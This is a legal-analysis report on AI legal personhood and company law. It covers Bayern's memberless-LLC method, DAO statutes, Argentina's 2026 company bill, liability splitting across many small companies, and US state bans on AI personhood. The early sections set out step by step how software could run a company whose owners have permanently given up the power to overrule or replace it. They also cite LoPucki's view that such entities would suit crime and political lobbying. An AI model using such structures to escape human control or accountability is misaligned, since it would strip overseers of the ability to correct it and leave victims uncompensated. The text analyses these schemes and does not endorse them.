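An AI system that controls a company can do most of what a legal person can do, because the company is already a legal person. The company signs the lease, owns the money and appears in court, while the AI system decides what to sign and buy. No judge or legislature has to recognise the AI system as a legal person. Normally the company's owners can overrule or replace the system, so it remains their tool. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law lets the owners give up that power permanently.

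### How a company could lose its owners

Bayern's method uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible American type of company. Its owners, called members, have limited liability. They govern it largely through a private contract, the operating agreement, and can write almost any rules they like into it. Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) sets out four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
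2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular software system decides.
3. The founder transfers the system's hardware and the rights in its software to the LLC.
4. The founder resigns, which leaves the LLC without members.

Suppose the system rents out storage space online. After the fourth step, customers still have contracts with the LLC, and it still owns the fees they pay. The operating agreement makes the system's decisions the company's decisions, and no human inside the company can change them. The state can regulate the LLC, and customers can sue it. Bayern notes that the system would need some way to hire a lawyer, since a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default.

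Bayern claims only that software would gain the everyday powers of a legal person. The LLC would still be the legal person, and a public register would list it like any other LLC. Thousands of such companies could be trading without any country having legally recognised AI systems.

### The objection that a company needs a member

The main dispute is over the founder's resignation. Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, objected that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member left. According to Bayern, Scherer relied partly on definitions, such as New York's description of an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", and partly on the view that the result is too absurd for legislators to have intended.

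Bayern replies that a statute's definitions do not override its working rules. New York's statute describes situations in which an LLC without members does not dissolve. Virginia lets people create an LLC before it has any members, so a lawyer can keep one ready for a future client. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model for state statutes, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Even if an LLC does dissolve, this only starts a winding-up period, which can last for years.

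These examples show that an LLC can exist without members for a time. They are weaker evidence that it can do so forever, because lawyers form shelf companies for future owners. Bayern's argument rests on statutes, and a judge who disliked the result could read them differently.

Bayern therefore suggests ways around the problem. A founder could create two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other and then resign from both. Each company would still have a member, and software would run both. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to always vote no. The company would then have human members, but they could never get enough votes to change anything. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubts Bayern's reading of the statutes on memberless companies but accepts that the two-company arrangement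 would work.

It is also unclear who would challenge such a company. Bayern imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out that a robot lives there. They have lost nothing, and if a court dissolved the company, it would have to decide who got the house. A creditor with an unpaid bill would have a better reason to sue, but would want payment rather than a ruling on the company's membership.

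The method needs only one state to allow it, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company is registered to questions about its internal governance. An LLC that was valid in one state could do business in the others.

### Why LoPucki thinks states could not stop it

LoPucki calls a company that software controls without human participation an "algorithmic entity". He thinks such an entity would have its greatest advantage in crime, because police cannot arrest it and the prospect of prison does not deter it. A company also gives the software an identity to do business under, so customers and suppliers need not know they are dealing with a program. Since American companies may spend money on elections, LoPucki expects that such entities could also campaign against laws that restrict them.

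Bayern thinks legislatures could easily forbid the arrangement. LoPucki replies that states compete to sell company registrations, which brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005, and that a founder facing a ban in one state would register in another. LoPucki's objection also applies to the statutes some American legislatures have considered that would forbid AI systems to own or manage companies.

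Enforcing a ban would also require officials to know who controls each company. LoPucki cites researchers who sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. In 2018 a bill to make American companies disclose their owners seemed to have no chance of passing. Congress passed a version in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

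The competition between states is real, but LoPucki probably overstates how much software adds to the danger. Criminals can already hide behind companies whose listed directors are paid strangers, and software that holds cryptocurrency can pay for things without a company. The new difficulty is that investigators might trace every layer of ownership and find nobody to charge.

### DAO laws in Wyoming and the Marshall Islands

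Some legislatures have passed laws to allow companies run partly by code. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is run by rules in software on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Its token holders typically vote on proposals, and programs called smart contracts carry out the results.

Token holders wanted legal status for their DAOs mainly to protect themselves from liability. In 2023 a federal judge in California let victims of a theft from a DAO called bZx argue that its token holders were partners, and so personally liable. Another judge there fined its successor, Ooki DAO, after nobody appeared in court to defend it. The judge found that Ooki DAO was a "person" under the federal commodities statute although it had never registered as a company.

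Wyoming's 2021 law lets a DAO become an LLC. According to Dilendorf's *Forming and operating a Wyoming DAO LLC* (2021), the founding document must state that the company is a DAO, and ordinary LLC law covers what the DAO rules leave out. As passed, the law let founders choose management by algorithm, but only if somebody could update the smart contracts. The ordinary LLC rules on replacing a departed last member within 90 days also apply, so the law does not settle the argument between Bayern and Scherer. The Marshall Islands passed a DAO Act in 2022 that also lets DAOs register as LLCs.

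Neither statute mentions AI as an owner or gives software its own rights. UNCITRAL (2026), the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws, compared national rules and found that no jurisdiction treats DAOs as a wholly new kind of legal person. Legislatures fit them into existing forms, most often LLCs, foundations and associations. A founder could connect an AI system to a DAO's smart contracts, but the human token holders would still own the DAO.

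### Argentina's company-law bill

Argentina's government, under President Javier Milei, went further in a bill it sent to Congress on 29 May 2026, which would replace a company law in force since 1972. Stanciuc describes the bill's "non-human corporations" as entities that are run by AI agents or robots, can sign contracts and hold assets, and need not have human shareholders. The bill would explicitly allow an ownerless company, which Bayern has to fit into statutes written for other purposes.

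The bill covers automated companies, which use AI or other algorithms to run their business, and a new type of company for DAOs. Under articles 258 to 265, a DAO company's administrators must be human and listed in the public register. Its founding document must name a promoter, who sets the company up, and explain how the code ensures that only identified people can hold its tokens. If everybody permanently loses access to the code through no fault of the members, the company dissolves.

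The promoter has unlimited liability only for obligations from the company's formation, and that liability ends once the company is properly registered. After that, the company pays from its own assets for its debts and for harm its code causes. Administrators are liable for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of their powers, and breaches of the law, the company's rules or their instructions. If a DAO's software cheated a customer a year after registration, the customer could sue the company but not the promoter, and could hold an administrator liable only by showing that the administrator had done something wrong.

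Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) reports that he saw no reason to think such companies would be less safe. Another official, Paula Taddei Farfán, argued that the 1972 law suited a different economy and that letting owners design their own companies would lower costs and increase investment. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that critics raised concerns about liability, state supervision, money laundering and jobs. The committee did not vote.

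Sturzenegger's claim is hard to test, since there are few if any such companies to compare with ordinary ones. It also does not address the critics' main point, that an automated company might leave its victims with nobody to pay them even if it causes fewer accidents than a human-run one.

Lawyers in Argentina disagreed about how much the bill would change. Some stressed that recognising DAOs gives AI no legal personality, since human administrators stand behind the code. Critics of DAOs often say that fixed code cannot adapt to events its programmers did not foresee. A modern AI system running a company can adapt, but its owners may be less able to predict what it will do. Yuval Harari, who criticised the plan, has warned more generally that AI systems with a company's rights could grow rich and buy political influence.

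A separate proposal on the website of Argentina's lower house, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would give automated companies full legal personality and limited liability. But each would need a permanent human representative living in Argentina, who would answer for the system's lawful operation and for the company's obligations to tax authorities, workers and consumers. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, the administrators and members who had allowed this would become personally liable for debts arising during the vacancy. Anyone who in practice controlled an anonymous DAO, or profited from it, would have unlimited liability.

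The penalty for leaving the post empty gives members a strong reason to fill it. The penalty would have no effect on a company that had lost all its members and human administrators, so it depends on the registry noticing the vacancy before that happens.

The government bill stalled in committee until the governing party revived it in August, according to Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*. Later that month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the party's senators, announced that it would be amended. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that every automated company would need a responsible person, either a human or another legal entity, and concludes that this rules out companies with no human participation.

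That conclusion depends on the final wording. Bullrich spoke of "responsables físicos", meaning human beings, but also said that the administrators should include at least one legal entity able to control the automated systems. If another company can fill that role, an automated company might appoint a second automated company, much as Bayern's two LLCs own each other. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring any chain of administrators to end with a named human.

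The bill was in the Senate's General Legislation Committee on 20 August, and it does not appear to have left by early December 2026. Both chambers would still have to pass it.

### One company or a thousand

Zucca's analysis, summarised on Legal Theory Blog, is about who would pay for the harm if Argentina, or anywhere else, allowed companies run by AI systems. Limited liability already protects owners from a failed company's debts, but the work of creating and running each company limits how finely they can divide a business. Software removes most of this work, so an owner could put every agent in its own company.

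A hypothetical firm has $10 million and runs 1,000 AI agents. Each agent has a 1% chance every year of causing an accident that costs somebody $500,000. The firm can keep all its agents in one company, put them in companies of five, or give each one its own company with $10,000. The total assets are the same in each case.

| Structure | Assets per company | What one victim can collect | Owner's expected cost per year | Owner's saving if accidents halve |
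|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 company | $10 million | $500,000 | About $5 million | About $2.5 million |
| 200 companies | $50,000 | $50,000 | About $490,000 | About $240,000 |
| 1,000 companies | $10,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

If a safety measure that halves the accident rate costs $1 million a year, only the owner of the single company has a financial reason to buy it. The other owners would spend far more than they saved, even though the measure would leave the public $2.5 million better off. If a lawsuit costs $20,000, nobody will sue a company that has $10,000, so the owner of the thousand companies may pay nothing.

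This is why Zucca thinks requiring each company to hold a minimum amount of capital does little good. The thousand companies could all meet a $10,000 minimum. Forcing the agents into groups of five helps only slightly, since the owner still escapes 90% of each loss. Courts can sometimes ignore such a structure and make the owner pay, but the victim usually has to prove some abuse beyond the company's small size.

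The SIMOSO proposal has a similar weakness. It would require insurance only from automated companies above a certain size or level of risk, so an owner might avoid the requirement by splitting the business. But the proposal would also require groups under common control to register their whole structure, and it would keep existing rules that hold a parent company liable for using a subsidiary to harm others.

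### When every company runs on the same model

Compulsory insurance works best when accidents happen independently. Suppose each of the 1,000 companies has a 1% chance a year of causing a $50,000 loss. An insurer would expect about ten claims a year, totaling $500,000, and could cover them by charging each company a little over $500 a year.

Now suppose the companies all run on one model, and the 1% is the chance that a hidden flaw makes them all fail in the same year. The average yearly loss is still $500,000, but the insurer has no claims in 99 years out of 100 and owes $50 million in the other. Premiums of about $500 a company would cover only a small fraction of that. The insurer would need a large reserve or other insurers to share the risk. If many more companies used the model, those insurers might also face claims from the same flaw.

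Insurance rules may not require that reserve. A common standard makes insurers hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. If the chance of the shared failure were 0.4% a year instead of 1%, an insurer could meet the standard while holding nothing against that failure. Cutting the chance from 0.4% to 0.1% would save victims an average of $150,000 a year without lowering the insurer's required capital. Zucca argues that such rules can leave the prevention of rare shared failures almost entirely unrewarded.

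The model's developer is best placed to find the flaw, so Zucca wants the developer to bear the cost. Zucca compares the arrangement with securitisation, in which a bank makes loans, bundles them and sells them to investors. Regulators generally require the seller to keep at least 5% of the risk, so that it has some reason to lend carefully. If all 1,000 companies fail and pay out their $10,000 each, they cover $10 million of the $50 million and leave $40 million unpaid. Under a 5% rule the developer would owe $2 million of that. Zucca concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of the $40 million, or the whole $50 million if nobody can check how carefully it worked.

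Zucca would also add up the liabilities of companies under common control, which would defeat the purpose of splitting a business into a thousand companies. Combining the two rules would make limited liability for AI companies much less risky to the public, but it would remove much of the reason for splitting a business among them. Developers would probably also charge more for their models or refuse to supply some customers.

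Bayern's companies would be hard to fit into this scheme. Once the founder has resigned from 1,000 LLCs, no common owner remains whose liabilities a court could add up, and the founder may have left with the profits. Victims could turn only to the developer, if they could identify one. *How to Count AIs* (2026) offers a partial answer, an "algorithmic corporation" that humans would own but that could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Requiring human owners would give courts someone to look for, but those owners might not be able to pay.

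## State laws that bar AI personhood

While Argentina's Senate considers companies run by AI systems, American state legislatures have mostly moved the other way. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed exclusion statutes, laws declaring that AI systems are not, or cannot become, legal persons. No AI system was a legal person in those states beforehand, so the laws' effect is to limit what judges and officials can decide later.

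### The four statutes

Idaho was the first state to bar AI personhood. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, traces the law to Representative Tammy Nichols, who introduced it in February 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", which arguably covered humans and companies, and she replaced it within a week. The final version denies personhood to "environmental elements", AI, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects, but preserves the status of companies and other entities that Idaho law recognised before July 2022. It does not define personhood or name the officials it binds. However, it appears among the rules on who can be a party to a civil lawsuit, so it most clearly affects judges.

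Utah's 2024 law is the most thorough. It bars any "governmental entity" from granting or recognising legal personhood for eleven things, including AI and weather. Counsel Stack's *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101* (2026) shows that this term covers courts, the Legislature, local councils and any other state or local body that makes rules or decides cases. The Utah Legislature (2024) defined legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of any other kind of person, so the ban covers the legal status of companies as well as that of humans. Because the definition includes obligations, the law probably also stops a Utah judge from giving judgment against an AI system for breaching a duty of its own.

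North Dakota considered a ban like Idaho's that also named corporations. The version that took effect in April 2023, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, only defines "person" in the state's code. The word means an individual, an organisation or a government body, and does not include AI, animals, inanimate objects or environmental elements. Tennessee's law of April 2026 also defines "person", and excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine", according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *HB 849*.

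Defining "person" to exclude AI systems does less than banning AI personhood. If a Tennessee fraud statute applies to any "person", a judge cannot read it as applying to the bakery's flour-buying agent. But the definition does not stop anyone from creating a new status for AI systems under another name, which is why Liebman leaves North Dakota out of the group.

### Bills in other states

| State | Proposal | How far it had got by December 2026 |
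|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | Ban on AI personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026; not law |
| Missouri | Several bills in 2025 and 2026 | Senate committee hearing in 2026; not law |
| Ohio | HB 469 | Not law; session about to end |
| Wisconsin | AB 959, including a ban on marriage | Failed |
| Washington, South Carolina | Bans using Utah's list | Introduced; not law |
| Pennsylvania | Ban on AI personhood | Introduced; not law |
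| Kentucky | Ban on AI personhood and on using AI as a shield from criminal liability | Announced in September 2026 |

Oklahoma's bill came closest, but Eger (2026) reports in *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* that most of the state's AI bills stalled in 2026. In *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, Trau (2026) expected Ohio to pass no AI legislation before the lawmakers' December deadline, so HB 469 will probably lapse and have to be reintroduced.

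Published counts of these measures differ because they use different criteria. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, Tony Rost's essay in The Regulatory Review, gives "at least nine" states that have introduced or enacted them. Rost names nine states with a law or a current bill, and still lists Tennessee's as pending. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a May 2026 report by Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander, gives twelve. Smith and colleagues count every state that has considered a bill since 2022, including bills with "related provisions". Wisconsin, for example, is missing from Rost's list. The Kentucky proposal is more recent than both counts. Four states have enacted such measures, or two (Idaho and Utah) if only outright bans are counted, as Liebman does.

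### Ohio's bill, clause by clause

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* shows how much further the newer bills go. Its sponsor, Republican Thaddeus Claggett, chairs the House Technology and Innovation Committee. The bill first defines AI broadly enough to include any software that simulates human problem solving, even by fixed rules, so a 1990s chess program would count.

It then declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under Ohio law. Nobody may grant them any form of legal personhood or consider them conscious or self-aware. It also voids any marriage between an AI system and a human or between two AI systems.

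AI systems also could not serve as officers, directors or managers of a company, or in a "similar role". This ban might rule out Bayern's ownerless LLC if a court decided that software making all the company's decisions was its manager. It would not affect a company whose human manager approves whatever the software proposes.

The property clause bars AI systems from owning anything, including bank accounts and digital assets. Whatever a system earns belongs to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation", but a different company may be responsible for each. If the bakery's agent resold spare flour at a profit, the bakery, the agent's seller and the model's developer could each claim the profit.

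The liability clauses would matter most to victims. The owner or user who directed or employed an AI system would be responsible for harm it causes, whether or not they used it properly. Developers and manufacturers would be liable for defects, and claims against the system itself would be void. Read literally, this goes well beyond California's AB 316, which only removes a defence. The rival mill whose flour the agent falsely called contaminated could collect from the bakery even if the bakery had been careful. The bill is loosely drafted, though. It defines "owner" to include whoever creates the system, so a developer might be liable as an owner for misuse, even though the bill excuses developers from that liability.

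The remaining clauses require owners to supervise risky systems and report serious accidents, and provide that calling a system "aligned" does not by itself excuse anyone. A victim could hold a parent company liable by proving, for example, that it had deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying damages. Someone harmed by one of the thousand $10,000 companies in Zucca's analysis would have to prove something like this.

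Most of the clauses in this bill that would help victims concern people and companies. They would work just as well without the declaration about sentience or the ban on marriage.

### The sponsors' reasons

The early laws were mainly about rivers and animals. Nichols told an Idaho committee that the farming industry had raised the issue with her. She cited an orangutan, apparently Sandra from Buenos Aires, that had supposedly kept its personhood on moving to Florida, and a planned Texas brothel whose robots were to get workers' rights. Liebman calls such stories apocryphal. In Utah, Representative Walt Brooks complained that environmentalists were using personhood "as a weapon", and residents who wanted legal rights for the Great Salt Lake testified against his bill. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) attributes North Dakota's law to its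 sponsors' fears of digital systems replacing human government.

Since 2025 the bills have focused on AI, and sponsors most often give human accountability as the reason. Claggett wants to stop people and companies from shifting blame to their software, and told NPR, "It is the human responsible before the court" (Kaste, 2026, *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*). Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, wants to prevent anyone from using AI as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

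Religion is often a second reason. Claggett has cited *imago dei*, the doctrine that humans alone bear God's image, and Tennessee's Senate sponsor, Mark Pody, wanted a line between man-made systems and "God-created life". Pody's colleague Michele Reneau pointed to child safety and mental health, including suicides by people, some of them teenagers, who had become attached to chatbots. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) also lists AI chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, mentioned people trying to marry AI companions and said AI should have no more rights than a hammer.

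An exclusion statute serves these aims unevenly. It does not help a teenager attached to a chatbot, because the attachment does not depend on the chatbot's legal status. It helps accountability a little by ruling out an argument that defendants rarely make, though AB 316 addresses that argument without mentioning personhood.

Opposition has weakened as the bills have narrowed to AI alone. By Liebman's count, Republicans in Idaho and Utah voted 162 to 5 for those states' broader bills, and Democrats voted 34 to 3 against them. The Tennessee and Oklahoma houses passed their AI-only bills with two votes against in each, so Democrats must have voted for them too.

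### Shared wording

Legislators have copied much of the text from one another. According to Rost, bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all use Utah's eleven categories and definitions. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 721* therefore bans personhood for "atmospheric gases" and "an astronomical object" as well as AI. A second group of bills focuses on sentience. The summary of the Missouri House's 2025 *HB 1462* describes a ban on treating AI as having "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings", and Ohio's bill uses the same phrase.

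In *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, Smith, Caviola and Alexander report ample evidence of coordination across state lines and almost no organised opposition. The matching text means that twelve states did not each study the question and reach the same view, but it does not by itself show who drafted it, since a legislator can copy a statute from a public website. As with Thaler's patent cases, a few people account for much of the apparent agreement.

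### Settling a scientific question by vote

Critics object most strongly to the declarations about consciousness. Experts disagree about whether an AI system could be conscious, and legislation cannot change whether one is. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median answer put the likelihood of AI gaining inner experience of some kind in the next decade at between 25% and 30%. He accepts that current systems are probably not conscious, but objects that none of the laws has a sunset clause, which would end the ban unless legislators renewed it, or requires a review if the science changes. He proposes a ten-year limit, or a mandatory review if a body such as the National Academies reports a material change.

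This objection fits the Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin bills better than the laws in force. The Idaho, North Dakota and Utah statutes do not mention consciousness, and neither does the summary of Tennessee's. Rost is also wrong that every such law closes the question "permanently", because a legislature can repeal it. A sunset clause would make such a law expire unless legislators renewed it.

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) argues that an agent with goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so a court that could take these away might deter it from breaking the law. A ban prevents states from testing this idea. The article suggests narrower laws against particular dangers, such as AI voting or marriage. Liebman adds that the statutes are inconsistent because they limit personhood to humans while protecting companies. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*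 notes that the same states have declared embryos to be people.

Supporters answer that if legislatures wait, courts could move toward AI personhood without them. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, observes that law develops by analogy, and that a plausible argument for AI personhood could start from the rights of companies. American history supports this concern, since Chief Justice Waite's remark about railroads became a precedent within three years without a vote by any legislature. Hoel and Aguirre expect pressure for AI rights to keep growing, partly because developers design AI systems to seem human. Pody argued for drawing the line while AI "is still in its infancy".

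Supporters of these laws have a reasonable case for barring AI personhood, since a statute leaves the decision to elected legislators, who can reverse it. They have no comparable defence of the clauses on consciousness. Those clauses add a factual claim that the ban does not need, because a court can refuse to let an AI system own a house without deciding whether the system feels anything.

### How far a state ban reaches

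An exclusion statute is ordinary legislation, so it ranks below the state constitution and generally cannot bind later legislatures. Utah's statute names the Legislature among the bodies it binds, but a later Utah law creating AI companies would still prevail. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project asked a Utah court to strike down the statute as vague and unconstitutional. According to Liebman, the judge dismissed the case in May 2025 because it was not one a court could decide, which left the statute's validity untested. Rost's essay still describes the suit as pending.

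Congress and the federal courts, not the states, decide who counts as an inventor or an author, or as a "person" under the US Constitution, so none of these statutes would have affected Thaler's cases. But a federal judge hearing a claim under Utah law would normally have to apply Utah's ban. Claggett hopes that enough states will pass bans to persuade Congress to enact a national one.

The statutes in force also do not affect the mildest kind of attribution. Software can still make contracts for its users in all four states, because the user is the party to the contract.

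Company law is the most likely source of conflict. AI Frontiers notes that the laws in force do not address whether something that is not a person can run a company. According to Liebman, Linda Halsey argued in 2024 that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the legal personality of companies that operate through AI. The conflict can be avoided if the company is the legal person and the AI system only makes its decisions. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring something like a single-member LLC run entirely by an AI agent. If Delaware registered the company, Idaho could treat it like any other out-of-state company. If Delaware made the agent itself the legal person, Idaho's ban would apply "notwithstanding any other provisions of law", and an Idaho judge would probably refuse to let the agent sue.

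Even then the ban might not protect an Idaho customer. Suppose the agent won a $50,000 judgment against the customer in Delaware over an unpaid bill. The US Constitution generally requires states to enforce the judgments of each other's courts, even when their own law would have led to a different result. An Idaho court would probably have to help the agent collect the money, even though Idaho does not recognise it as a legal person.

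## What has moved courts and legislatures

The triggers that people usually expect to bring AI systems legal status are proof that the system acts autonomously, a role in the economy, and harm that leaves the victim with nobody to sue. One way to test these triggers is to compare past cases. Idaho barred AI personhood before any AI system there had a claim to it, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person about 140 years after the tribes first petitioned over it.

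### Twelve cases side by side

The table also records whether an organised group wanted the result or the status, what the existing law provided, and who decided. "Conceded" means officials accepted the claimant's account of the machine without testing it. "New law" means the legislature wrote the rule. "Silent" means the existing law did not settle whether the entity counted.

| Case | Autonomy shown | Economic role | Harm with no one to sue | Organised backers | Wording of the law | Who decided | Result |
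|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, 19th century | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | New law | Legislatures | Legal person |
| Ships | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | In favour | Courts | Can be sued and seized |
| Hindu idols | No | Yes | No | Partly | Silent | Courts | Legal person |
| Whanganui River | No | No | No | Yes | New law | Legislature | Legal person |
| Happy the elephant | Yes | No | No | Yes | Silent | Court | Refusal |
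| Cecilia the chimpanzee | Partly | No | No | Yes | Silent | Court | Subject of rights |
| DABUS patents | Conceded | No | No | A small team | Against | Offices and courts | Refusal, except in South Africa |
| Thaler's US copyright claim | Conceded | No | No | A small team | Against | Office and courts | Refusal |
| Air Canada's chatbot | No | Yes | No | None | Silent | Tribunal | Airline liable |
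| DAO laws | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | New law | Legislatures | Registration as a company |
| Argentine company bill | No | Expected | No | Yes | New law | Legislature | Pending |
| State exclusion statutes | No | No | No | Yes | New law | Legislatures | Ban |

### Proof of autonomy

In these cases, nobody won legal status for an entity by proving that it acts on its own. Companies, ships and idols can't act without people, but lawmakers gave them standing. Happy the elephant had the best evidence of autonomy, which nobody rebutted, but she lost. Thaler also lost, even though officials conceded that his AI system acted on its own.

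Cecilia's case comes closest to an exception, but both sides had agreed on her move, so it is hard to know what the judge would have done if the zoo had fought it.

The autonomy of AI systems has so far affected the legal position of companies rather than that of the systems. Judge Lin let the claims against Workday go ahead partly because its software took part in hiring decisions. If other judges reason the same way, companies will bear more responsibility as the systems they sell become more capable, while the systems themselves will bear none.

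No court has yet heard disputed evidence about an AI system's autonomy under a law that left the question of status open. The closest comparison is Happy's case, where the judges worried more about the effects on farms and laboratories than about the quality of the evidence.

### Economic use

Companies, ships, idols and DAOs all had money or property at stake, so economic use looks like a better predictor of legal standing. But in each case the standing was useful to somebody else, such as a company's investors, a ship's creditors or a DAO's token holders.

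Trading software is the main counterexample. Businesses needed its contracts to be enforceable, and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act made them enforceable without treating the software as a person. Air Canada's chatbot also did useful work for its owner and gained no legal status.

Economic use seems to bring legal status when people gain from keeping the entity's money separate from their own. Someone who owns an AI agent can already do that by forming a company, so they have little reason to lobby for a new kind of legal person. The Argentine bill fits this pattern because it reforms company law and its supporters defend it on economic grounds. An agent without an owner would have no investors to lobby for it, however much business it did.

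### Harm

Courts and legislatures have responded to harm more often than to autonomy, but their response has depended on whether the victim could find someone able to pay. Courts let claimants sue the ship when its owner was absent, and the Elkins Act let prosecutors charge the railroad company itself.

Harm involving AI has mostly led to stricter or clearer rules for existing defendants, such as California's AB 316 and the EU's new Product Liability Directive. In 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law whose scope includes discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced. According to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, the law divides liability between the developer and the company using the system in proportion to their fault. The European Commission never proposed the "electronic person", which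 would have been a new defendant.

Most bans on AI personhood have come before any harm. Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's law, justified it with predictions. In an email quoted in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, she wrote that personhood for AI could undermine natural rights, which come from "the Creator—not algorithms", and could cause confusion in courts and contracts. Tennessee is a partial exception, because one supporter of its law cited suicides linked to chatbots.

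None of the AI cases in the table left a victim with nobody to sue, so this trigger is largely untested for AI.

### Statutory text and organised interests

A rival explanation accounts for most of the table without the usual triggers. It holds that judges follow the wording of the law where it gives an answer, and that legislators respond to the demands of organised groups. On this view, autonomy, economic use and harm matter only if they give such a group a reason to act.

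The wording of the law explains the court results well where it is clear. The patent and copyright wording was against Thaler, and he lost almost everywhere. The piracy statute was just as decisive against the owners of the *Malek Adhel*. Two animal cases outside the table also fit, since the constitution favoured the woolly monkey in Ecuador and the statute ruled out the elephants' claim in Colorado.

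But the law did not address the entity's status in four of the seven cases decided by courts, tribunals, or patent and copyright offices. In those four, the idols and Cecilia gained status, and Happy and the chatbot did not. *AI as Legal Persons*, by Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, draws on legal scholar Nadia Banteka's study of court decisions to describe how American judges handle such cases. Judges look mainly to statutes to decide whether an artificial entity is a person. Without one, they apply criteria that vary from case to case and are often circular. For example, a judge may ask whether the entity can sue or make contracts, although those powers would come from being a person.

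Organised interests better explain what legislatures have done. Investors got limited liability, the Whanganui tribes got a settlement, token holders got DAO statutes, and Idaho's farming industry, which had raised the issue there, got a ban. Opponents of AI personhood now have policy organisations on their side too. Ehrett, writing for the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, advises legislators and judges to treat AI as a tool and to reaffirm that ordinary product liability law applies to it.

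The explanation fits failed claims less well. The Nonhuman Rights Project is well organised but keeps losing in American courts. A defender of the theory could reply that Happy's claim threatened other people's interests and the Whanganui settlement did not. That is plausible, but it revises the theory to fit known results. Interests also explain little about timing, as the tribes' long wait shows.

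### How earlier choices shape later ones

Once lawmakers have classified something, the classification tends to spread to other laws. Novelli and colleagues call this path dependency and see it in the European Union, where the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive both treat AI as a product. A legislature that wanted to create electronic persons would have to change several connected laws. Novelli and colleagues think these laws arguably put an end to the "electronic person".

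Novelli and colleagues find the same effect in the academic debate, which depends partly on what scholars mean by a legal person. On what they call the singularist view, anything that can hold even one right or duty is a legal person, so a rule against mistreating an AI system might make it one. On the cluster view, a person needs a large set of legal powers and duties, like those of an adult or a company. They argue that optimism about technology encourages scholars to ask whether AI should have the large set, while doubt leads them to ask only about single protections.

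Novelli and colleagues' history of the debate supports this only in part. Scholars in the early 1980s asked mostly about particular issues, such as whether a computer could be an author. In 1992 the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who manages property for somebody else, and whether it could claim constitutional rights. Writers in the 2000s were more hopeful about legal personality. After the events of 2017, including the European Parliament's resolution and Sophia's citizenship, citations of Solum's essay roughly doubled. Yet Novelli and colleagues also report growing pessimism about broad personhood in the same years, when AI was improving fast and becoming a commercial success.

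They predict that courts are unlikely to recognise AI systems as persons without legislation, unless the systems first spend a long time exercising rights and filling social roles in practice, as companies did. They also expected rapid advances in AI to level off quickly, which has not happened. Their prediction about courts depends less on that expectation than on how judges read statutes.

### How much the comparison can bear

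Twelve cases are too few to separate the effects of six factors. Even if each factor could only be present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations. The cases are not independent either, since Thaler brought two of them and the DAO laws borrow from company law.

Famous cases are also overrepresented. Scholars write about the river that became a legal person and the elephant that nearly did, but rarely about the many machines, funds and animals for which nobody sought any status. A table of well-known cases therefore makes legal change look more common than it is, and it cannot show how often autonomous or economically useful things get no legal status.

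Other people could code the cases differently. A German court and a Swiss court doubted that any AI system invents without human help, so DABUS could defensibly be coded "No" for autonomy. Happy would then be the only entity in the table with proven autonomy, and the finding that proof of autonomy fails to move courts would rest mainly on her and the other American animals. The column for organised backers is even looser, because it codes both a national industry and a campaign group as "Yes". The results, which include being seized, owning land and being moved to a sanctuary, also have little in common except that the law treated something non-human as more than ordinary property.

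### Whether people would give an AI legal status

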